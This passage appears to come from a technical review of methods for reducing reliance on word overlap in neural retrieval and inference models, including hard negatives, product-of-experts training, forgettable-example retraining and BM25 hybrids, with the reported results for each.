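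The measure is only meaningful when compared with the result of a random choice. In the tests by Hagström and colleagues, BM25 ranked a correct text first about two thirds of the time for both the biomedical questions and the fact-checking claims. That is impressive for the biomedical questions, which had about 145 passages each. For the claims, a random choice would be right about half the time, so BM25 achieved only about a third of the possible improvement over chance.

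A low BM25 score is harder to interpret than a high one. The correct texts may be worded differently from the queries, the collection may contain planted near-copies, as MathNet-Retrieve does, or the labels may omit correct answers that BM25 found. Hofstätter and colleagues found that missing labels also affected TAS-B's results. They examined 472 queries for which BM25 ranked the labelled passage first and TAS-B failed to find it, and people judged TAS-B's top result relevant for 64% of them.

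## Attempts to reduce reliance on word overlap

Each attempted remedy also tests a possible cause of false matches. If changing one part of a system reduces them, that part probably helped to cause them. But a remedy can raise the score on the test it was built for and have little effect elsewhere.

### Larger models and longer training

Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, compared models of different sizes after one and six passes through the fine-tuning data. They tested the models on pairs with high overlap. They measured reliance on overlap as a model's accuracy where overlap suggests the right answer minus its accuracy where overlap suggests the wrong one. A model that followed overlap alone would score 100. The table gives medians of six runs on the lexical overlap part of HANS.

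| Model | Passes | MNLI | Overlap suggests the right answer | Overlap suggests the wrong answer | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 83.8% | 97.3% | 3.6% | 93.7 |
| BERT-base | 6 | 84.5% | 62.0% | 43.5% | 18.5 |
| BERT-large | 1 | 84.9% | 91.1% | 27.6% | 63.5 |
| BERT-large | 6 | 85.8% | 82.6% | 68.0% | 14.6 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 85.9% | 99.4% | 9.7% | 89.7 |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 87.1% | 98.0% | 76.8% | 21.2 |
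| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 87.8% | 99.8% | 81.4% | 18.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 89.3% | 99.6% | 92.4% | 4.2 |

The MNLI scores alone don't show most of this change. However, low reliance on overlap doesn't prove understanding. BERT-base's reliance fell by 75 points, but its average accuracy over the two groups rose only from about 50% to 53%, which is close to guessing. It had mostly stopped relying on overlap without learning a reliable alternative. RoBERTa-large, by comparison, averaged 96%.

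The pattern was weaker on PAWS, where RoBERTa-large relied on overlap slightly more than RoBERTa-base after six passes (70.9 against 68.2). The researchers also built a test, ALSQA, from a dataset in which some questions have no answer in the accompanying passage. Crowd workers reworded 365 questions to share more words with the passage while keeping their meaning, and the model had to decide whether each was answerable. The larger version of ELECTRA, a similar model, relied on overlap about half as much as the smaller one (18.1 against 37.1). Longer training changed either score by only about a point.

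Training for even longer may add little. When Rajaee and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base for 20 passes instead of three, its accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs rose only from 29.3% to 32.6%, and RoBERTa-base's stayed at 48.2%.

Bandel and colleagues suspect that larger models owe their advantage to pretraining. The large versions were 15% to 33% better than the smaller ones at predicting unusual sentences (measured by perplexity), but only 4% to 8% better at predicting common ones. Their greater improvement on unusual sentences might help them learn from the few training pairs that contradict the overlap rule.

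Using a larger model does not fully remove the influence of wording. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) found that a shared word form made internal activations more alike than a shared meaning did in nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. *Caliper* (2026) replaced familiar nouns in causal-reasoning questions, and the accuracy of nine frontier models fell by an average of 29.6 points on one benchmark and 18.0 on another. Smaller models lost 27.0 and 11.1 points. That experiment concerns familiar words rather than overlap between two texts, and replacing a noun can also remove information needed to answer the question.

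### Hard negatives

To mine hard negatives with BM25, a developer searches the collection for each training query, removes the passages labelled relevant, and uses the other top results as wrong answers. Suppose the right passage shares four words with the query and the mined passages each share six. Giving more weight to overlap would then raise the mined passages' scores more than the right passage's, so training reduces that weight. *Remining Hard Negatives for Generative Pseudo Labeled Domain Adaptation* (2025) notes that negatives chosen this way are biased towards exact term matches.

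Training a retriever only on BM25 negatives, the irrelevant passages that BM25 ranks highly, can make it worse than training on random ones. *Optimizing Dense Retrieval Model Training with Hard Negatives* (2021) counted how many irrelevant MS MARCO passages each retriever ranked above a relevant one. The average was 659 per query after training with random negatives and 2,432 after training with BM25 negatives. With the count capped at 200 per query to focus on the top of the ranking, random negatives still led to fewer errors (39.3 against 46.4). One likely reason is that a model trained only against passages that share words with the query is never trained to reject the rest of the collection.

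A fixed list of negatives also goes out of date, because the retriever soon ranks those passages low and the loss does not reflect which passages have replaced them. Developers can instead take negatives from the retriever's current results. The best combination in the 2021 study started with a mixture of fixed and random negatives, then retrieved new ones at every step, which reduced the capped count to 34.4. These counts include every kind of ranking error, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from relying less on overlap.

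Mislabelled negatives can teach a model to ignore word overlap even when it is good evidence. For the query "When did the Alder Bridge open?", BM25 might find the passage "The Alder Bridge opened in 1932". If no annotator has labelled it, training treats it as wrong and penalises the model for using the shared words. *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026), a survey, warns that such cases can severely degrade performance. One remedy is to check the negatives with a cross-encoder and discard any that look relevant.

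Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, used language models to find relevant passages that had been labeled as irrelevant and relabel them. This produced small gains in two retrievers' nDCG@10, of 0.7 to 1.4 points out of 100 on BEIR and 1.7 to 1.8 on AIR-Bench, for which the retrievers had no training.

### Equivalent statements in mathematics

A more direct approach is to train on texts that mean the same thing but are worded differently. *Does My Embedding Reflect That A = B?* introduced MELD, a test with 270 pairs of equivalent statements from different branches of mathematics. For example, the identity map is described in set theory as sending every element to itself, and in category theory as an arrow that changes nothing when combined with another arrow.

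The researchers trained two embedding models on about 118,000 statements from a library of computer-checked mathematics. Each statement came in three or four forms, including code for the proof checker Lean and an English description. The researchers used contrastive training, with different forms of the same statement as matches.

| Test | Qwen3-Embedding-8B, before → after | Octen-Embedding-8B, before → after |
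|---|---|---|
| MELD, Recall@1 | 17.0% → 27.2% | 25.0% → 28.9% |
| Finding statements in the library, nDCG@10 | 0.559 → 0.653 | 0.653 → 0.667 |
| Duplicate questions on MathOverflow, nDCG@10 | 0.859 → 0.821 | 0.855 → 0.816 |
| Finding statements useful for a proof, nDCG@10 | 0.136 → 0.103 | 0.143 → 0.103 |

MELD contains no Lean code, so the models had transferred some of what they learned to a new kind of rewording. But both became worse at finding duplicate questions on MathOverflow, a forum for mathematicians. This task is the closest to ordinary question matching. The researchers suspect the training was too specialised.

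### Projections for reversed meanings

Karim (2026), in *Small Learned Projections for Semantic-Reversal-Aware Retrieval with Spectral Acceleration*, left the embedding model unchanged and trained a small correction to its output. Each training case has a statement, a paraphrase and a trap, which is a near-copy with a different meaning. One statement gives a dose of the drug metformin as 500 mg, and its trap says 5,000 mg. The correction is a matrix that reduces each embedding from 1,024 numbers to 11 or 32. Training penalises it whenever

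cos(statement, trap) − cos(statement, paraphrase) + margin

is above zero. Another part of the loss preserves the similarities between other texts.

Karim trained one matrix for each of four fields (law, medicine, patents and finance), with about 300 cases per field. With the original embeddings, the trap ranked in the top ten for 81% to 100% of queries. With the matrix, no trap ranked in the top ten in collections of up to about 100,000 texts, and the paraphrase stayed in the top ten for 93% to 99% of queries.

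These results are from the training cases. When Karim applied each matrix to the other three fields, between 30% and 85% of traps reached the top ten. That is better than no correction, but part of the improvement comes from shortening the vectors. In all twelve of these transfers, fewer traps reached the top ten than with a random projection of the same size. In four of them, however, more traps did so than with principal component analysis, a standard compression method that uses no information about traps.

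When the legal queries were reworded, only one of 194 traps reached the top ten, but the paraphrase now appeared there for only 79% of queries. The matrix is not meant to cover new pairs, even of a familiar type, so someone has to list in advance the pairs that are dangerous to confuse. A company could do that for its standard contract terms, but a public question forum could not.

Training on PAWS questions had a similar limit, since the benefit carried over only partly to sentences from Wikipedia.

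### Product of experts

Product-of-experts training changes the training objective, not the data. Researchers first train a weak model that can use only the suspected shortcut, such as a few measures of word overlap. They then freeze it and train the main model, computing the loss on a combined prediction. To get this prediction, they multiply the two models' probabilities for each label and rescale the results to add up to 1. After training, they discard the weak model.

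Suppose 100 training pairs have high overlap and 90 of them match. The weak model gives each pair a 0.9 probability of matching, and the untrained main model gives 0.5. The combined probability is

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9.

With the logistic loss, each pair raises or lowers the main model's score by the difference between the pair's label (1 or 0) and the predicted probability.

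| | Ordinary training | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|
| 90 matching pairs push the score up | 90 × 0.5 = 45 | 90 × 0.1 = 9 |
| 10 non-matching pairs push it down | 10 × 0.5 = 5 | 10 × 0.9 = 9 |
| Net push | 40 up | 0 |

Ordinary training strongly rewards the main model for answering "match" when overlap is high. Adding the weak model removes that reward, so the main model can improve only by learning what distinguishes the 90 matching pairs from the 10 non-matching ones.

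*Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019) justifies multiplying the two models' predictions by assuming that, once the label is known, the shortcut gives no further information about the rest of the example. This assumption is doubtful for word overlap, which affects most other features of a sentence pair. Researchers don't always have to specify the shortcut in advance. In *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020), the weak model is an ordinary classifier that finds easy patterns by itself.

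### Retraining on forgettable examples

*Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* also starts with a weak model, one that averages word vectors and ignores word order. The researchers trained it for five passes and recorded which examples it never learned, or learned and later got wrong. They then fine-tuned BERT on all the data, and afterwards for three more passes on these forgettable examples alone.

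In Quora's full training set, matching pairs had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.51, compared with 0.34 for other pairs. Among the 71,116 forgettable pairs, the averages were 0.48 and 0.49, so overlap no longer indicated a match. The extra training raised BERT's accuracy on PAWS from 34.5% to 48.8%, still well below the score for always answering "different", and lowered its accuracy on Quora from 90.9% to 89.0%. On HANS, accuracy rose from 62.9% to 70.5%, but only to 63.6% after extra training on randomly chosen examples, so the choice of examples mattered.

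Some of the gain on HANS came from retraining moving the best threshold to the usual 0.5. The original BERT could partly separate entailed pairs from the others, but only with a much higher threshold. Such a shift would not help a search engine that only ranks its results.

### Do these gains carry over?

Rajaee and colleagues compared both methods on BERT, using a small transformer as the weak model for the product of experts.

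| Training | MNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 98.5% | 29.3% |
| Forgettable examples | 82.7% | 91.8% | 55.9% |
| Product of experts | 80.0% | 71.6% | 62.2% |

The product of experts more than doubled accuracy on pairs where word overlap is misleading, but lowered it by 27 points on pairs where overlap helps. Neither method reduced the reverse bias at low overlap.

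Retraining on the forgettable examples may help for some reason other than supplying counterexamples to the overlap rule. When Rajaee and colleagues removed all the non-entailed pairs with full overlap from the retraining set, the gain on HANS hardly changed, and they leave open what caused it.

Results also vary between training runs. Product-of-experts training with shortcuts that *UNMASK* found automatically raised BERT's accuracy from 9.5% to 54.3% on non-entailed pairs with overlapping words, but the standard deviation over three runs was 19 points.

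Moosavi, de Boer and colleagues (2020) checked whether the benefit extended to other tests in *Improving Robustness by Augmenting Training Sentences with Predicate-Argument Structures*. Training BERT with a product of experts aimed at overlap raised its accuracy on the lexical overlap part of HANS from 62.9% to 69.1%, and by 13 to 16 points on the other two parts. On a separate "word overlap" stress test, accuracy barely changed, from 59.5% to 59.1%.

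This apparent failure to transfer is weak evidence about new cases of high overlap because the stress test, despite its name, tends to lower the share of words the two sentences have in common. It adds "and true is true" to the end of the second sentence in each pair, and the first sentence usually lacks some of these words. The result fits the finding that these methods do nothing for low-overlap pairs.

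Moosavi and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT on SWAG, where a model chooses which of four endings best continues a description. A classifier given only word overlap scored 26%, close to chance. BERT scored 81.1%, but only 27.7% when one wrong ending was the description with its subject and object swapped, such as "a key holds up someone". It had apparently come to prefer repeated words even though overlap wasn't correlated with the right ending in its fine-tuning data. Product-of-experts training can't correct this, because the data has no overlap pattern for a weak model to learn.

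Annotating the training sentences with who did what to whom raised the score from 27.7% to 47.1% but lowered the score on the ordinary test by two points. The same annotations slightly lowered RoBERTa's scores on HANS, so a method that helps one model may not help another.

### Treating easy solutions as suspect

Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021), in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, propose that anything a very small network can solve is probably a shortcut. They give each training example the weight

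w = 1 − p,

where p is the probability the small network gives to the correct label. An example that it gets right with 95% confidence has a weight of 0.05 when the large network trains.

They tested this on pictures, adding a short coloured line to 30% of the training images, red for one class and blue for the other. The small network's weights identified the altered images with 91.5% accuracy. A large network's weights were 70.0% accurate, the same as calling every image unaltered. Training with the small network's weights made the large network more accurate on images whose line had the wrong colour for their class, but slightly less accurate on ordinary tests.

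BM25 could replace the small network in retrieval, since it takes little compute and can use only shared words. A neural retriever's success on queries that BM25 already solves is poor evidence that it understands meaning. But a shared rare name is often the reason a passage is relevant, unlike a coloured line, which has nothing to do with what a picture shows. Giving less weight to every query that BM25 solves could therefore make retrievers worse at matching rare names. Formal and colleagues found that many retrievers already gave these names too little weight.

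### Combining BM25 with dense retrieval

Developers can avoid that loss by keeping BM25 in the finished system. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Complement Lexical Retrieval Model with Semantic Residual Embeddings*, did this with CLEAR, a dense retriever that learns from BM25's errors. Its training uses wrong passages from BM25's results and requires the dense score of the right passage to exceed that of the wrong one by

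1 − 0.1 × (BM25 score of the right passage − BM25 score of the wrong passage).

During training, CLEAR uses BM25 scores to set how large a lead the dense model must give the right passage over the wrong one. If BM25 gives the right passage 20 and the wrong one 8, the required lead is −0.2, so the dense model has little to learn. If the BM25 scores are 5 and 15, the required lead is 2. At search time, CLEAR adds half the BM25 score to the dense score.

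| System | nDCG@10 on 43 MS MARCO queries |
|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.506 |
| Dense retriever | 0.594 |
| BM25 plus a dense retriever trained without regard to BM25's scores | 0.664 |
| CLEAR | 0.699 |
| CLEAR, trained with random wrong passages | 0.553 |

Simply adding the scores produced most of the improvement over the dense retriever. Combining the two methods helps because they find different passages. Chen and colleagues measured how far DPR's rankings agreed with BM25's, on a scale from 0 to 1, and got 0.08 to 0.17 on three datasets. CLEAR with random negatives did worse than the dense retriever alone (last row of the table), so the choice of negatives also matters. These systems used small BERT encoders, and a stronger embedding model would probably gain less from BM25.

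The method of combining the scores also matters. *LaPraDoR* (2022) multiplies the BM25 and dense scores, which makes the retriever more robust on unfamiliar collections. But a paraphrase that shares no words with the query has a BM25 score of zero, so its combined score is zero however similar the embeddings are. In the train example, the cyclist's dense score would have to be more than 3.2 times the apples' to make up for its lower BM25 score.

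Karim did not test a hybrid that includes BM25, but expects it to help little with reversed meanings, because BM25 scores a statement and its reversed version almost equally. The same goes for changes in word order, which BM25 ignores.

### Rewriting and re-ranking

Rewriting a query with a language model can add words that the collection uses. This changes which words overlap, but the retriever still relies on overlap as much as before. In the pandas example, rewriting helped BM25 but made the embedding model's ranking worse. Searching with both the original and the rewritten query would guard against this, but it would require a second search and a call to a language model.

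Re-ranking with a capable language model gives the best results on deliberately misleading candidates, such as those in MathNet-Retrieve, and requires no training on them.

The obstacle is running time. In Hagström and colleagues' largest test, GPT-4o took 270 times as long as BM25 on a laptop. A system can save time by re-ranking only ten or twenty candidates, but then the first search has to find the right text despite its different wording. Embedding models often failed to do this for the most heavily disguised MathNet problems.
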